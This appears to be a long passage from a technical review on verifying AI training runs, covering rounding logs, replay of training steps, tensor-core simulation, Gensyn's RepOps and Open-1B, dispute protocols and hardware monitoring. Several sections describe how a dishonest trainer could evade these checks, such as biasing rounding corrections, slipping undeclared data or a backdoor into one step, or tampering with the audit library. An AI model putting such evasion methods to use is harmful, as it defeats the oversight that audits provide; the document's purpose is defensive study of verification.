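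The method's main weakness is the size of its logs. ResNet-50's log for a single step is about as large as the model, and logging all 100 passes through the data would take about 7.5 terabytes. The log grows with the number of intermediate results, and so with the amount of data in each batch. GPT-2 processed 512 tokens per step, and its log took about 39 kilobytes per token. At that rate, a batch of 4.7 million tokens would produce about 180 gigabytes of log per step, even for a model as small as GPT-2.

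The verifier needs only about 25 of ResNet-50's 456 million entries per step, but the trainer doesn't know in advance which ones. Rounding more coarsely makes disagreements rarer. With five or six fewer bits kept, the measured steps needed no corrections and accuracy didn't fall, though training took longer. A long run could still need corrections, and missing one is enough to break the match.

The slowdown for a large run would probably be greater than these times suggest. The baseline is training without rounding or disk writes, so the figures don't seem to include the slowdown from using FP64. Developers train large models mostly in 16-bit or 8-bit formats, which AI chips process many times faster than FP64. The method is still far faster than producing a cryptographic proof of correct training, which would spare the verifier the replay. Srivastava and colleagues cite a proof system that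 needs 22 minutes for one training step of a 10-million-parameter image model on 16 images. Their own method took 6 seconds for a similar task.

Srivastava and colleagues left distributed training to future work. In principle, GPUs could also round and log the result of each all-reduce, but nobody appears to have tested how much these results differ between clusters or how much the extra logging would slow communication.

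#### A dishonest log

Following the trainer's log gives the trainer some influence over the replay. If *n* results fall close enough to a rounding boundary, the trainer can choose which way each one rounds and release whichever of the 2^*n* possible models it prefers. Srivastava and colleagues argue that this choice matters little because the models are so similar. The distance between the weights of two models trained on different GPUs was about 1.1, compared with 133 for two models trained on the same data in a different order, so a client who would accept any order of the data should accept any of these models.

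This is reassuring but not conclusive, because the team measured the effect of accidental differences, not of choices made to achieve a goal. At 25 corrections per step, a run of 78,000 steps offers about two million opportunities to make such choices.

The paper also assumes that the verifier follows the log only when its own result is near a rounding boundary, but the correction procedure it describes doesn't check for this. Suppose the verifier computes 1.238, which rounds to 1.24. If the log records "down", the procedure returns 1.23, even though no GPU that ran the step correctly would have rounded that way. A verifier should reject any log that contains such a correction. Results computed in FP64 normally differ by far less than the spacing of FP32 numbers, so the check can be strict.

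### Finding the disputed step

If the replay fails, the verifier can show where by comparing hash trees with the trainer, as described earlier. Srivastava and colleagues adapted this binary search from a protocol for settling disputes on blockchains. Suppose both trees cover 1,024 checkpoints, and the weights first differ at checkpoint 700. The search starts like this:

1. The roots differ, so the parties compare the nodes for checkpoints 1 to 512. These match, so the fault is in the second half.
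2. The nodes for 513 to 768 differ, so the fault is in that quarter.
3. The nodes for 513 to 640 match, so the fault is between 641 and 768.

After ten comparisons, the parties know that checkpoint 699 matches and checkpoint 700 doesn't. The search works because once two sets of weights differ, they almost always stay different.

The procedure also protects an honest trainer, since the verifier can't simply assert that the training was wrong. A trainer who doesn't reveal a requested node before a deadline fails the audit. The client can hire several verifiers, and one honest verifier is enough to expose a fault.

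The verifier has to repeat the whole run to build its own tree. If it samples a segment instead, it starts from one of the trainer's checkpoints and has to search only the steps in that segment.

### Simulating the tensor cores

Rounding logs require the trainer to change how it trains. Hawkeye, a system by Badash and colleagues, requires no change to training and simulates the GPU's matrix multiplications on an ordinary processor. NVIDIA doesn't fully document how its tensor cores add, so the team worked it out by testing them with carefully chosen numbers.

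The first test finds the order of addition. A tensor core multiplies 16 pairs of numbers and adds the products to an accumulator, which holds the running total. The researchers give a group of these terms large values that cancel out, such as 2^20 and −2^20, and make all the other terms tiny. If the hardware adds the group separately, the large values cancel before any tiny value is added to them, and the result is the same as if the group had been zero. If a tiny value is added to a large one first, the tiny value is lost to rounding. The researchers can reconstruct the order by trying every possible group.

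On Ampere GPUs such as the A100, the tensor core adds the first eight products to the accumulator, then adds the other eight to the result. On Hopper GPUs such as the H100, it adds all 16 products and the accumulator at once.

Another test measures precision by adding 1, −1 and a small number 2^−*c*, and increasing *c* until the result becomes zero. The smallest number that still gave a nonzero result was 2^−24 on Ampere, and Hopper keeps one more bit. Further tests showed that both generations cut off the extra bits instead of rounding to the nearest value.

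These rules predict when the two generations will disagree. Suppose the first product is 2^30, the second is −2^30, the ninth is 1 and all the others are zero:

- An A100 adds the first eight products and gets 0. It then adds the 1, so the answer is 1.
- An H100 adds everything at once. Next to 2^30, its smallest unit is 2^5, or 32, so it drops the 1 and the answer is 0.

Hawkeye's results matched the GPUs' exactly for 100,000 random multiplications of 16-by-16 matrices. Khattak and Mikaitis (2025), in *Accurate Models of NVIDIA Tensor Cores*, independently found the same groups of eight and sixteen. Some of their results for other chips and formats are in this table:

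| GPUs | Input format | Products added at once | Bits kept after the binary point |
|---|---|---|---|
| V100 | 16-bit | 4 | 23 |
| A100, A30, L40S | 16-bit | 8 | 24 |
| H100, H200, B200 | 16-bit | 16 | 25 |
| L40S | 8-bit | 16 | 13 |
| H100, H200 | 8-bit | 32 | 13 |
| B200 | 8-bit | 32 | 25 |

The L40S and A100 use the same 16-bit arithmetic, which casts further doubt on the Hawkeye paper's example in which the two chips produce different results.

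No set of tests can cover every input. A sum of 16 products of 8-bit numbers, for example, has about 10^77 possible inputs. Khattak and Mikaitis compared their models with real GPUs on up to ten million random inputs per case, yet they learned of one unusual rule for extremely small numbers only after a user reported a mismatch. So if a simulated replay fails, the verifier should repeat the disputed multiplication on a real chip before accusing the trainer.

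*Accurate Models of AMD Matrix Cores* (2026) extends this work to AMD's MI100, MI200 and MI300 series. A verifier of a mixed cluster could therefore simulate both vendors' matrix units, but not yet a full training step on either vendor's hardware.

### From small products to a whole model

Hawkeye doesn't cover attention or convolution, and it leaves connecting the method to a complete model for future work. Cankaya went further with a simulator that reproduces every intermediate value of a 4-billion-parameter language model, Qwen3-4B, as it ran on an A100. This required imitating the attention kernel, the compiler's fused operations and the special function units. For exponentials alone, the simulator uses a 4-gigabyte table of the GPU's results for every possible 32-bit input.

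The simulator also matched single blocks of the model on an L40S and an H100, except for one multiplication on the H100 with a short input of 100 tokens. For that multiplication, cuBLAS used a proprietary kernel that Cankaya hadn't decoded, and 38% of the outputs differed. Switching on the H100's confidential mode didn't change any of these results. This is some evidence that a verifier can replay work from a protected GPU on an unprotected one, but it covers only inference on a single GPU.

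Neither simulator reproduces a complete backward pass, so neither can replay a whole training step. The trainer would also have to avoid the atomic additions described earlier, because no simulator can predict their order.

#### Recovering the library's order of addition

Reproducing a large multiplication requires knowing how the library divides long sums, as well as the tensor core's rules. Yang and colleagues worked out how cuBLAS divides them in September 2026. One of their tests uses a sum of 576 products that are all zero except for three: a tiny number in the first position, and a large number next to its negative. The researchers repeat the sum with the large pair in different positions. When the pair is in the same section as the tiny number, the result is zero. When the pair reaches position 192, counting from zero, the result is the tiny number, because the pair now cancels in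 a separate section. The first section is therefore 192 products long.

The team ran such tests for every type of result that cuBLAS returned when queried for its choice of kernel, and used the findings to build the Triton versions described earlier. On a GB300, a recent NVIDIA system, these versions matched cuBLAS for all but 60 of 110,813 random 16-bit shapes. The other 60 differed because of the bug in cuBLAS. For example, multiplying a row of 8,648 ones by a column of 8,648 ones should give 8,648, but cuBLAS returned 8,640 because it divided the sum into nine sections of 960 and left out the last eight products. A simulator has to copy such errors, because a correct multiplication would not match an honest trainer's result.

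The rebuilt kernels may also reduce the need to preserve old chips. The H100 and B200 have the same 16-bit tensor-core arithmetic, so a B200 that adds numbers in the same order as an H100 should get the same result. cuBLAS wouldn't do this by itself because it chooses the order separately for each chip. Yang and colleagues' description of a multiplication doesn't depend on a particular machine, but they haven't tested whether it gives the same bits on different machines. The verifier would also have to emulate the H100's special function units.

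A trainer could avoid the need to work out the order of additions later by fixing it from the start. Yang and colleagues added a mode to Triton's compiler that adds neighbouring numbers in pairs, then adds neighbouring sums in pairs, and so on, however many threads the kernel uses. In tests on the GB300 and H100, 19 of 27 results were within 10% of the speed of kernels with no fixed order. The mode applies to sums outside the tensor cores and doesn't change how the tensor cores round. RepOps, by contrast, is a library of operations designed to give the same bits on any hardware.

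### What simulation costs

Hawkeye took about 48 seconds to multiply two 4,096-by-4,096 matrices on an Apple M4 Pro, a laptop processor. One such product requires 2 × 4,096^3, or about 137 billion, operations. Training takes roughly six operations per parameter for each token, so one step of a 1-billion-parameter model on 4.7 million tokens requires

6 × 10^9 × 4.7 × 10^6 ≈ 2.8 × 10^16 operations.

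That is about 205,000 of these products, so at 48 seconds each, the step would take 114 days. A faster program and more processors would help, but simulating whole segments of a large run isn't realistic.

Simulation is better suited to spot checks. The product has 16.8 million output numbers, and simulating one of them takes about three millionths of a second. A verifier with a laptop could check a thousand numbers from each of many multiplications in a few seconds, if the trainer supplied the inputs and had committed to the outputs. This would catch a trainer who used different arithmetic throughout, but because it checks only a sample, it would probably miss one who altered a few numbers.

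Simulation could also settle disputes. If the two parties used GPUs to narrow their disagreement to a single multiplication of this size, a judge without a GPU could check it in under a minute.

Cankaya is more optimistic about the computing power needed to check inference, estimating that about 30 server processors could simulate 3,200 responses a day from a model that uses 100 billion parameters per token. If 0.1% of the records were false, a day's checks would have a 96% chance of catching at least one. But the estimate assumes that simulation reaches a tenth of a server processor's practical speed, which is over 500 times faster than Hawkeye ran on the laptop. Server processors are much faster than laptop processors, but probably not 500 times faster, so the simulator would also have to become considerably more efficient.

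### Does a match identify the chip?

A matching replay shows which arithmetic the trainer used, but several chips can share the same arithmetic. In Cankaya's tests, an H100 and an H200 produced the same bits, so *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* (2026) overstates what rounding differences can show when it says they uniquely identify a GPU model. *Hardware and Software Platform Inference* (2024) describes earlier research that sorted platforms into classes with the same numerical behaviour, which is a better approach.

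In ordinary use, chips with the same tensor-core arithmetic can still give different results. The A100 and L40S differed in Cankaya's tests, most likely because the library chose different kernels for them and because their special function units use different tables. These differences help identify a trainer's chip if the trainer isn't trying to hide it, but a dishonest trainer could make an L40S add in the A100's order and imitate the A100's tables. The software also matters. *Locking Machine Learning Models into Hardware* (2024), which proposes using hardware fingerprints to stop a stolen model from running on other machines, warns that driver updates and small chip revisions could cause problems.

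A match is stronger evidence that the trainer didn't use chips with different arithmetic. To pass off work done on A100s as the work of H100s, a trainer would have to simulate the H100's tensor cores for the whole run, because it doesn't know which steps the verifier will check. This would be far too slow at speeds close to those above. But a trainer could declare H100s and secretly use faster B200s for 16-bit training. A verifier who relied on the replay to count computing power would then underestimate how much the trainer had.

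Replay also can't distinguish two chips of the same model. *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification* (2026) takes measurements that differ slightly from one chip to the next. In 480 runs on 24 H200s, measurements from the same chip were generally closer to each other than to those from other chips, though some varied widely. Such a fingerprint can help show that a particular GPU is present, but not that it did the training.

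The choice of kernels affects how much the verifier can learn from a match. Batch-invariant kernels make a replay easier because the verifier doesn't need to know the batch size, but the verifier also can't learn the batch size from the results. Cankaya suggests that an agreement could require kernels whose results depend on whatever the verifier wants to check. For example, the H100 and B200 differ in their native 8-bit arithmetic, so a rule that some multiplications must use it would help distinguish them. The trainer could still keep a few H100s for those multiplications, so the multiplications would have to make up a large share of the work.

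## Training with arithmetic that gives the same bits on any hardware

A trainer can avoid hardware differences by using operations that round the same way on every chip, the second option in Hatta's R3. The verifier can then replay steps on whatever machine it has, so replay no longer requires the manifest to name the trainer's accelerator. RepOps, the most developed example, comes from Gensyn, a company that builds tools for decentralised AI.

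### How RepOps fixes the arithmetic

Every number in a matrix product is a sum, and its exact bits can depend on the order in which its terms are added, but not on whether the GPU computes other sums at the same time. RepOps at first followed a rule described in *Verde* (Arun, St. Arnaud and colleagues, 2025), under which the chip works on many sums in parallel but adds the terms of each one in sequence, from first to last. Small matrices produce too few sums to keep the chip busy, so multiplying 256-by-256 matrices took about three times as long as with PyTorch's usual kernels.

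Fixing the order of operations isn't enough, because different chips and compilers can also give different results for a single operation. The version of RepOps that Donaghy and colleagues describe never uses fused multiply-adds, so it rounds after every multiplication and every addition. It also sets extremely small numbers to zero on all hardware, because Apple's GPUs already do this to FP32 numbers below about 10^−38, while CPUs and NVIDIA's GPUs keep them by default. RepOps computes functions such as exponentials and sines with its own code instead of the chip's lookup tables.

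The same seed can give different random numbers on different GPUs because the chips divide the draws among their threads differently. RepOps computes the random number at position *i* directly from the seed and *i*, so how the threads divide the work doesn't change the numbers.

Even taking an average can give different bits on different hardware. To average six numbers, a processor divides their sum by 6, but NVIDIA's software multiplies it by a rounded value of 1/6. With three significant digits, 5.00 / 6 gives 0.833, while 5.00 × 0.167 gives 0.835. Gensyn's training code therefore multiplies by the rounded reciprocal on every machine.

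### Settling a dispute between two providers

Verde is a procedure for a client with little computing power who pays two or more companies to run the same training job. If their results differ, a referee, who can be the client, finds out which company is wrong. The method requires honest companies to get identical bits on different GPUs, so Arun and colleagues built RepOps for this purpose.

Suppose the job has 8,000 steps and each company has saved a checkpoint every 400 steps. The referee compares the two companies' 20 checkpoint digests and finds the first pair that differs. Both companies rerun the 400 steps leading up to that checkpoint with a digest every 20 steps, then rerun the disputed 20 with a digest at every step. Each has repeated 420 steps, or about 5% of the job, and the referee knows the first step where their results differ.

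For that step, each company lists every operation with digests of its inputs and outputs. The referee looks for the first entry that differs:

- If the companies disagree about which operation comes next, the referee checks the model's definition.
- If they disagree about an input, the referee traces it to the checkpoint or to the earlier operation that produced it.
- If they disagree only about an output, the referee recomputes that one operation, which takes about a hundredth of the resources needed to run the model.

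Each checkpoint's digest is the root of a Merkle tree built from these entries, so a company can't change its account of a step once the search has begun.

The referee gets the right answer if at least one company is honest, but accepts a false result if all of them are dishonest. The client also pays for the whole job at least twice, which few would do for a very large run. The procedure is more affordable for settling a disagreement between two auditors about one segment.

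Arun and colleagues compared RepOps with PyTorch on single GPUs. Training a language model with about 1 billion parameters took 67% longer with RepOps on an A100 and 374% longer on the older T4. DistilBERT, which has 66 million parameters, took roughly four times as long on both. The overhead for large matrix multiplications is given as below 30% in the paper's introduction, but in its benchmarks it is about 35% on a T4 and 60 to 70% on an RTX 3090.

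These figures understate how much RepOps would slow training for a large developer. Both RepOps and the baseline ran in FP32, and by default PyTorch doesn't use tensor cores for FP32 matrix multiplications. Developers normally train in formats that do use tensor cores, which would make the baseline much faster.

### Open-1B

In September 2026, Gensyn released Open-1B, a language model with 1.61 billion parameters trained entirely with RepOps. The run processed 400 billion tokens in 80,957 steps on six servers with eight H100s each. It took 29.5 days, of which 27.8 were active training. Engineering problems split it into seven segments. Each restart went back to an earlier checkpoint and repeated some steps, and the team used the hashes of those steps to check that the restarted run matched the original.

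A replay must process the same text in the same order as the cluster did. Most data loaders change the order when the number of GPUs changes. Open-1B has one fixed sequence of 4,097-token text windows, which depends only on the seed and the list of data files. GPUs take turns drawing from it. With 48 GPUs, GPU 5 takes windows 5, 53, 101 and so on, and with 24 GPUs it takes 5, 29, 53 and so on. Gensyn also had to avoid shuffling the files with Python's built-in hash function, which gives different values each time Python starts.

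#### Adding the gradients in a fixed order

In most of the run, each step had 288 small batches, or six per GPU. The gradients were added at three levels:

1. Each GPU adds the gradients of its six batches in order.
2. Within a server, the GPUs exchange pieces of their gradients without adding anything. Each GPU then adds the eight versions of its piece in order of GPU number.
3. The servers add their totals *s*0 to *s*5 in pairs: ((*s*0 + *s*1) + (*s*2 + *s*3)) + (*s*4 + *s*5).

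The second level replaces an NCCL operation whose order of addition can vary. Adding the same gradients on a single device gave a result within about one part in 10^11 of NCCL's, but the bits differed.

To replay a step, one machine does the work of all 48 GPUs in turn. It computes each GPU's gradients, adds them in the order above and then updates the weights. It adds each set of gradients to a running total, so it never has to hold all 48 sets, and it can move totals it doesn't need yet to disk. Gensyn's auditing program runs on NVIDIA GPUs, Apple's chips and ordinary x86 and ARM processors.

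Donaghy and colleagues describe the run as bit-exact "independent of device count and topology". This holds for a replay that imitates the original 48 GPUs. But a new run on 24 GPUs would add up 12 batches on each GPU before the first exchange, which groups the sums differently and would generally change the weights. The manifest must therefore still record the number and grouping of GPUs for each part of the run. In a comparison of earlier systems, *CertiSum* notes that Gensyn reports no replay on a different number of devices.

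The paper also does not report how many steps anyone has replayed on other kinds of hardware, or how long a replay takes. Its speed tests allow a rough estimate of the replay time. One server processed 42,100 tokens per second, or about 5,300 per GPU, so a single H100 would need about 15 minutes for a typical step of 4.7 million tokens. A laptop or a consumer GPU would take longer.

### What it cost

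The team compared RepOps with PyTorch's compiler, using the same model and data. The figures are thousands of tokens per second:

| Servers | PyTorch, 16-bit | RepOps, 16-bit | RepOps, 8-bit | RepOps, 8-bit, with hashing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 288 | 23.6 | 42.1 | 40.0 |
| 2 | 534 | 46.8 | 82.7 | 74.9 |
| 4 | 923 | 91.8 | 159.7 | 132.7 |
| 6 | 1,136 | 129.1 | 217.5 | 169.4 |

On one server, PyTorch was 12.2 times as fast as 16-bit RepOps and 6.8 times as fast as the 8-bit version that Gensyn used. On six servers, it was 5.2 times as fast as the 8-bit version. The gap narrowed because the servers had a slow network, which slowed PyTorch proportionally more since it spent less time computing, and not because RepOps became more efficient. A faster network would probably bring the ratio back towards 6.8.

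The 5.2 figure also excludes hashing. During the actual run, every GPU hashed its share of the data, weights, optimizer state and gradients at every step. This took about 6 seconds, or 21% of the step time on six servers. Counting this time, PyTorch was 6.7 times as fast and could have processed the 400 billion tokens in about four days.

Some of this overhead is avoidable. The system copies the data to the CPU before hashing it, but Gensyn plans to hash on the GPU instead. Hashing only every tenth step would cut the average overhead to 0.6 seconds per step, though it would make a mismatch harder to locate.

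The fixed-order all-reduce between servers took 1.13 times as long as NCCL's on two servers, 1.59 times on four and 3.54 times on six. It sends the full set of gradients in every round, and the number of rounds grows with the number of servers. Six servers also need extra rounds because six isn't a power of two. The all-reduce took only 2.6 of the 28 seconds in a typical training step, and most of Open-1B's slowdown came from the arithmetic on each GPU. The all-reduce would matter more in a large cluster, since pairing 1,024 servers takes ten rounds.

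### Why Gensyn chose 8-bit integers

Tensor cores add floating-point numbers differently from design to design, as Badash and colleagues showed, so a library that must produce the same bits on every chip can't rely on them for 16-bit sums. Integers avoid this problem. An H100 multiplies 8-bit integers (int8) and adds the products as 32-bit integers without rounding, so the order of addition makes no difference as long as the total fits in 32 bits. The largest possible product is 128 × 128 = 16,384, and a 32-bit integer can hold the sum of about 131,000 of these. The longest sums in Open-1B's 8-bit layers have 16,384 terms, so they fit. A chip without 8-bit tensor cores can compute the same integers with ordinary instructions.

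The 8-bit format made the model worse. After 400 billion tokens, its training loss was about 0.2 higher than that of the same model trained with PyTorch in 16 bits, so it typically gave the correct next token a probability about 18% lower. For comparison, Open-1B's loss on held-out text fell by the same amount between 50 billion and 400 billion tokens. The two runs also used different software, but differences in rounding order are unlikely to explain such a large gap.

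The format also made training less stable. Converting weights to 8 bits requires choosing a step size, the distance between neighbouring values. Gensyn first let the model learn these step sizes, but after about 2,000 training steps they grew too large and the gradients became erratic. Gensyn solved this by recalculating the step sizes from the weights at every training step, which added about 2% to the training time.

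A trainer could avoid the loss in quality by using RepOps in 16 bits, but training would take about 1.7 times as long on six servers. Either the lower quality or the slower training is a serious obstacle for a developer competing to release a better model.

### Exact sums instead of a fixed order

*CertiSum*, the system behind the 200-step match between NVIDIA and AMD chips described earlier, suggests that the overhead could fall a great deal. It trains with 4-bit numbers on tensor cores, where fixing the order of additions isn't enough because vendors round the intermediate sums differently. CertiSum therefore looks for sums that need no rounding.

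The 4-bit numbers in a row are whole multiples of a common unit, so their products are too. FP32 can store every whole number up to 2^24, or 16,777,216, exactly. If the products are *x*1, *x*2 and so on in that unit, and

|*x*1| + |*x*2| + ... < 2^24,

then no partial sum can exceed the limit. For example, 6,000,000, −5,000,000 and 3 have absolute values that add up to 11,000,003, so every chip gets 1,000,003 in any order. (The system also checks that the unit itself isn't too large or small for FP32.) In a test on educational web text, FP32 was wide enough for 99.2% of the results. CertiSum uses quick upper bounds to identify most of these, and recomputes the others exactly. It sends attention and nearly all the multiplications for weight gradients straight to slower, exact kernels.

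On AMD's MI350X, exact sums added 12 to 61% to the time of a training step with the larger inputs, compared with the same system without them. Training was still at least as fast as the 16-bit training the team measured. The added time depends on the data, and steps were 16 to 22% slower on source code than on web text.

Exact sums also remove the dependence on layout that Open-1B has. The team moved a run from one GPU to four and then through three other layouts, switching every 40 steps. The losses matched those of an uninterrupted run on one GPU at all 200 steps. Without exact sums, the losses began to differ at the first switch, and the difference later reached 4.2%.

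These tests used at most four GPUs. Layouts that split sums between GPUs were tested only on AMD's chips. The four-GPU test that ran on both vendors' chips divided the work without splitting any sum. CertiSum is good evidence that bits can match across hardware without a fivefold overhead, but nobody has yet used it for a complete training run.

### The claim that a single hash is proof

Donaghy and colleagues report that Open-1B's training run ends in a single hash. Like a signed manifest, the hash only fixes the claim about how the model was trained, and the evidence for that claim has to come from people who replay the training steps. The hash alone therefore doesn't support their statement that it "definitively proves that the model was trained exactly as declared."

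Suppose a dishonest trainer uses undeclared data in one step and then continues normally. Every later step follows correctly from the one before it, so only a replay of the altered step would expose the change. An auditor who replays 300 of the 80,957 steps at random has a 0.4% chance of finding it. The auditor would have to replay 76,910 steps, or 95% of the run, to have a 95% chance. One altered step could be enough for a backdoor, since most steps contain 1,152 sequences of 4,096 tokens.

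In practice, auditors would check longer stretches, because Gensyn released a checkpoint only every 100 steps. To check the last step before a checkpoint, an auditor has to compute the 99 before it too. The checkpoints divide the run into 810 segments. At the speed estimated above, a typical segment takes one H100 about 25 hours. Checking 95% of the run would take about 840 H100-days, compared with about 1,330 for the run itself.

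Gensyn proposes sharing this work among many volunteers. If 810 volunteers had an H100 each, they could check the run in about two days, but a dishonest trainer could volunteer to check the segment it altered. The organiser should therefore assign each segment at random to several volunteers. If a tenth of the volunteers work for the trainer, the chance that only they check the altered segment is 1% with two volunteers per segment and 0.1% with three. When volunteers disagree, a referee can use Verde to find out who is right.

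A complete audit rules out undeclared data, but it doesn't show that the model is safe, because the declared data has about 332 million documents and a replay reproduces the effect of any harmful ones.

### Who can inspect the checking tool

Gensyn released Open-1B's training code and auditing program, but the paper calls RepOps "proprietary", so the company that trained the model also controls the library that auditors use to check it. Gensyn also sells the same approach for inference, and its *Reproducible Execution Environment (REE)* says that this product includes proprietary components, which users download from the company's servers.

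This allows a version of Thompson's attack. If RepOps altered a certain calculation whenever it detected a particular model, every audit would repeat the alteration and the hashes would still match. Auditing on a different chip wouldn't expose this if the RepOps versions for both chips came from the same source code. There is no evidence that RepOps does this, but an auditor who distrusts the trainer has no reason to trust the trainer's library.

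Publishing the source code would help, as would an independent second implementation. RepOps is better suited to reimplementation than NVIDIA's libraries because its results are supposed to follow from a short list of rules. The original rule for matrix multiplication fits in nine lines of code. An auditor could write a slow version of each operation in another language, feed it inputs from a replay and compare the outputs.

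Getting the same bits on any hardware requires a precise specification of the arithmetic, and the public descriptions of RepOps disagree. The Open-1B paper says that RepOps keeps multiplication and addition separate, but Gensyn's *Internals*, which documents the inference product, says that all its sums use fused multiply-adds. Each may be accurate for a different version. A checker written from the wrong description would produce different bits than an honest run.

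### What the manifest still has to record

The name "RepOps" therefore doesn't identify the arithmetic, which a new release can change. Gensyn says that version 0.6.0 of the inference product changed the bits produced by one of its normalisation kernels. The product issues a receipt for each answer, and Gensyn's *Receipts* warns that receipts from earlier versions may fail a check with version 0.8.0. Users should check an old receipt with the version that produced it. The receipt states that version, but the receipt's hash doesn't cover it, so someone could change the stated version without changing the hash. A training manifest should include a digest of the RepOps files under the signed root.

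| Item | Does a replay need it? |
|---|---|
| Chip model | No, if RepOps supports both chips |
| Tuning results | No, if tuning changes only how the work is divided and not the order of each sum |
| NCCL's choice of algorithm for gradients | No, because Gensyn's own operations replace it |
| Number and grouping of GPUs, batches per GPU | Yes, because they set the order of the gradient sums |
| RepOps build | Yes, as a digest of the compiled files |
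| Compiler and its options | Yes, if anyone builds RepOps from source or compiles kernels during the run |
| Framework, training code and data loader | Yes |

The compiler stays on the list because fast-math or fused operations could undo the library's rules.

vLLM's *IsoExec* (2026) provides a useful model for recording individual kernels. vLLM is an open-source engine for running language models, and IsoExec is meant to make it compute the same values as the software that trains them. A machine-readable list names the implementation, version and chip architecture for each part of the model, along with every constant that can change the bits, such as the number of sections in a split sum. Developers must test an implementation for exact agreement before they can add it to the list.

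An auditor's compromised computer could display "match" for every step, so each audit report should list the hardware and the digests of the auditing program and the RepOps build. A lazy auditor could also copy the published hashes without replaying anything. To expose copying, the organiser can ask for a digest that the trainer never published, such as the digest of the gradient sum after adding the seventeenth GPU's gradients in a certain step. Two auditors of the same segment would each commit to their answer before seeing the other's.

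## Checking a run when the chip maker is not trusted

Suppose a government wants to check a training run in a rival country, and the trainer uses chips designed by a company in that country. The company holds the root key for the chips' certificates and signs their firmware. If the company helps the trainer, it can issue valid certificates for false reports, or sign firmware that always reports the approved digests. Vendor attestation then gives the government almost no more assurance than the trainer's word. The same problem arises when a trainer designs its own chips, as Google does.

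### Weight snapshots and training transcripts

*What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, written by Yonadav Shavit in 2023, sets out the first full scheme for governments to check each other's training runs. It has five steps:

1. At random moments, a chip's firmware pauses the chip, copies the weights in its memory to the host computer and keeps a hash of the copy. If the timing were predictable, the trainer could swap in other weights beforehand.
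2. The trainer keeps a transcript of every run.
3. Inspectors pick chips at random, check their serial numbers, look for signs of tampering and read the stored hashes.
4. For each stored hash, the trainer supplies hashes of a transcript that leads to those weights.
5. A cluster that both sides trust replays parts of the transcript and checks the result against the snapshot.

Inspectors need to examine only a small share of the chips. Suppose a trainer owns 100,000 H100s and secretly completes a run of 2.56 × 10^24 operations, the size of Google's PaLM language model, in 30 days. At full speed this takes about 990 chips, so a randomly chosen chip has a 1% chance of having taken part. If chips take a snapshot every ten days on average, one that took part has a 95% chance of having stored at least one. Each inspection therefore has about a 0.94% chance of finding evidence, and 245 inspections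 give a 90% chance of finding some. Repeated every 30 days, that is about 3,000 inspections a year. For a run 50 times as large, Shavit calculates that about 60 a year would be enough.

The snapshots still depend on the chip maker, because it signs the firmware that takes them. Shavit notes that a maker who colludes with the trainer could include a backdoor that disables logging. Shavit treats a full defence against such attacks as out of scope, but suggests that chip designers use open-source security hardware, which outsiders can search for backdoors. The verifier would also have to confirm that the finished chips match the published design by comparing a scan of the chip with its design files. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) lists this check as an unsolved research problem.

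Part of the scheme would record the toolchain directly. Because different programs keep their weights in different parts of memory, Shavit suggests that the firmware also log the compiled code on the chip, which inspectors can later match to the trainer's source code. The verifier would then have the kernels that ran, including any that a compiler generated during training. But this log, too, is only as trustworthy as the firmware.

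### A cluster that both sides trust

Replay doesn't need the chip maker's keys. In Shavit's design, the trainer first gives the verifier only hashes of the code, data and checkpoints. The trainer then loads the real files onto a cluster with no outside connection and no permanent storage. The cluster checks the files against the hashes, reruns the segments the verifier chose and reports "passed" or "failed" without ever showing the verifier the files. It can also test whether the data and the finished model follow agreed rules.

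The transcript contains the hyperparameters, the random seed, the data in order, and checkpoints that include the optimizer's state. Shavit doesn't specify a driver, library versions or a compiler. Instead, the cluster accepts any result within a small distance of the snapshot, and Shavit suggests building one trusted cluster for each type of chip to reduce compatibility problems. As described earlier, this tolerance makes forgery easier and can hide changes such as a different batch size. For an exact match, the cluster also needs the environment manifest and the files it identifies, such as the container and the compiled kernels.

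If the replay cluster uses the same type of chip as the trainer, the check again depends on the distrusted maker. The cluster has no outside connection, which makes it hard for the chips to leak secrets, but they could still return false results. If the chips in both clusters altered a certain calculation in the same way, the replay would match the original run despite the error.

Arithmetic that gives the same bits on any hardware is slower, but it would let the two sides replay the same steps, each on chips from a maker it trusts, and compare the results. If one maker's chips altered the computation, the results would differ unless the other maker's chips altered it in the same way. If the trainer used ordinary kernels, the two sides could at least check single multiplications by simulating the tensor cores on a processor that both accept.

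The verifier also faces a stronger opponent than the forgers described earlier, who start from a stolen model. A trainer knows the true transcript, and a government may be willing to spend more on a false one than the original run cost. Shavit leaves a provably secure test for false transcripts to future work. The verifier's advantage is that the trainer must commit to a transcript without knowing which tests the verifier will run. The International Atomic Energy Agency similarly keeps secret some of its methods for detecting nuclear activity.

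### How close these methods are to use

Scher and Thiergart estimate how feasible each method is and how long it would take to design and put in place:

| Method | Feasibility | Time needed |
|---|---|---|
| Registry of training transcripts | High | Under 1 year |
| Replay of parts of a run in a mutually trusted data centre | Medium | 1–5 years |
| Secure processors that monitor or restrict AI chips | Medium | 2–5 years |
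| Comparing power use and similar measurements with recorded signatures | High | Under 2 years |

"High" means they know of no major technical obstacle. "Medium" means the method needs some innovation that fewer than 200 experts could probably achieve in a year. These estimates assume political will comparable to the US response to the September 11 attacks, so they are much too optimistic for an ordinary research programme.

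Logging a chip's memory is one thing the secure processors in the third row could do. Scher and Thiergart's preferred near-term version puts an existing AI chip and a separate processor in an enclosure that destroys the chip if anyone tampers with it. They think one such design could be ready for testing in less than two years. This version suits a verifier who distrusts the chip maker, because an organisation that both sides accept could design the processor and the enclosure. But the processor might still have to rely on the AI chip to report its own memory correctly.

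Baker and colleagues describe other devices outside the chip, such as taps that record the traffic between chips. They conclude that trainers could probably get around both on-chip and off-chip methods until research makes substantial progress. In July 2025, their list of remaining tasks still included building small clusters that both sides can physically secure.

### Measuring the current a GPU draws

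Electrical sensors also need no help from the chip maker. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, clamped a probe to the power supply of one NVIDIA H200 and recorded 23.4 hours of current. The declared work was running a small language model and sitting idle. A program learned the patterns of this work and flagged any five-second window that looked different. Without learning from any examples of training, it flagged at least 99.9% of the windows that contained prohibited training, including training disguised in five ways, such as running it alongside inference or changing the timing of its steps.

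When run as a continuous monitor, the program detected all 188 episodes of training hidden between periods of inference, typically after three seconds. It raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work, but the GPU was idle for 8.35 of those hours. The remaining half hour or so of inference raised no alarms, but it was too short to rule out a rate of several false alarms an hour. Even one false alarm per 8.8 hours on each of 10,000 GPUs would mean about 27,000 false alarms a day.

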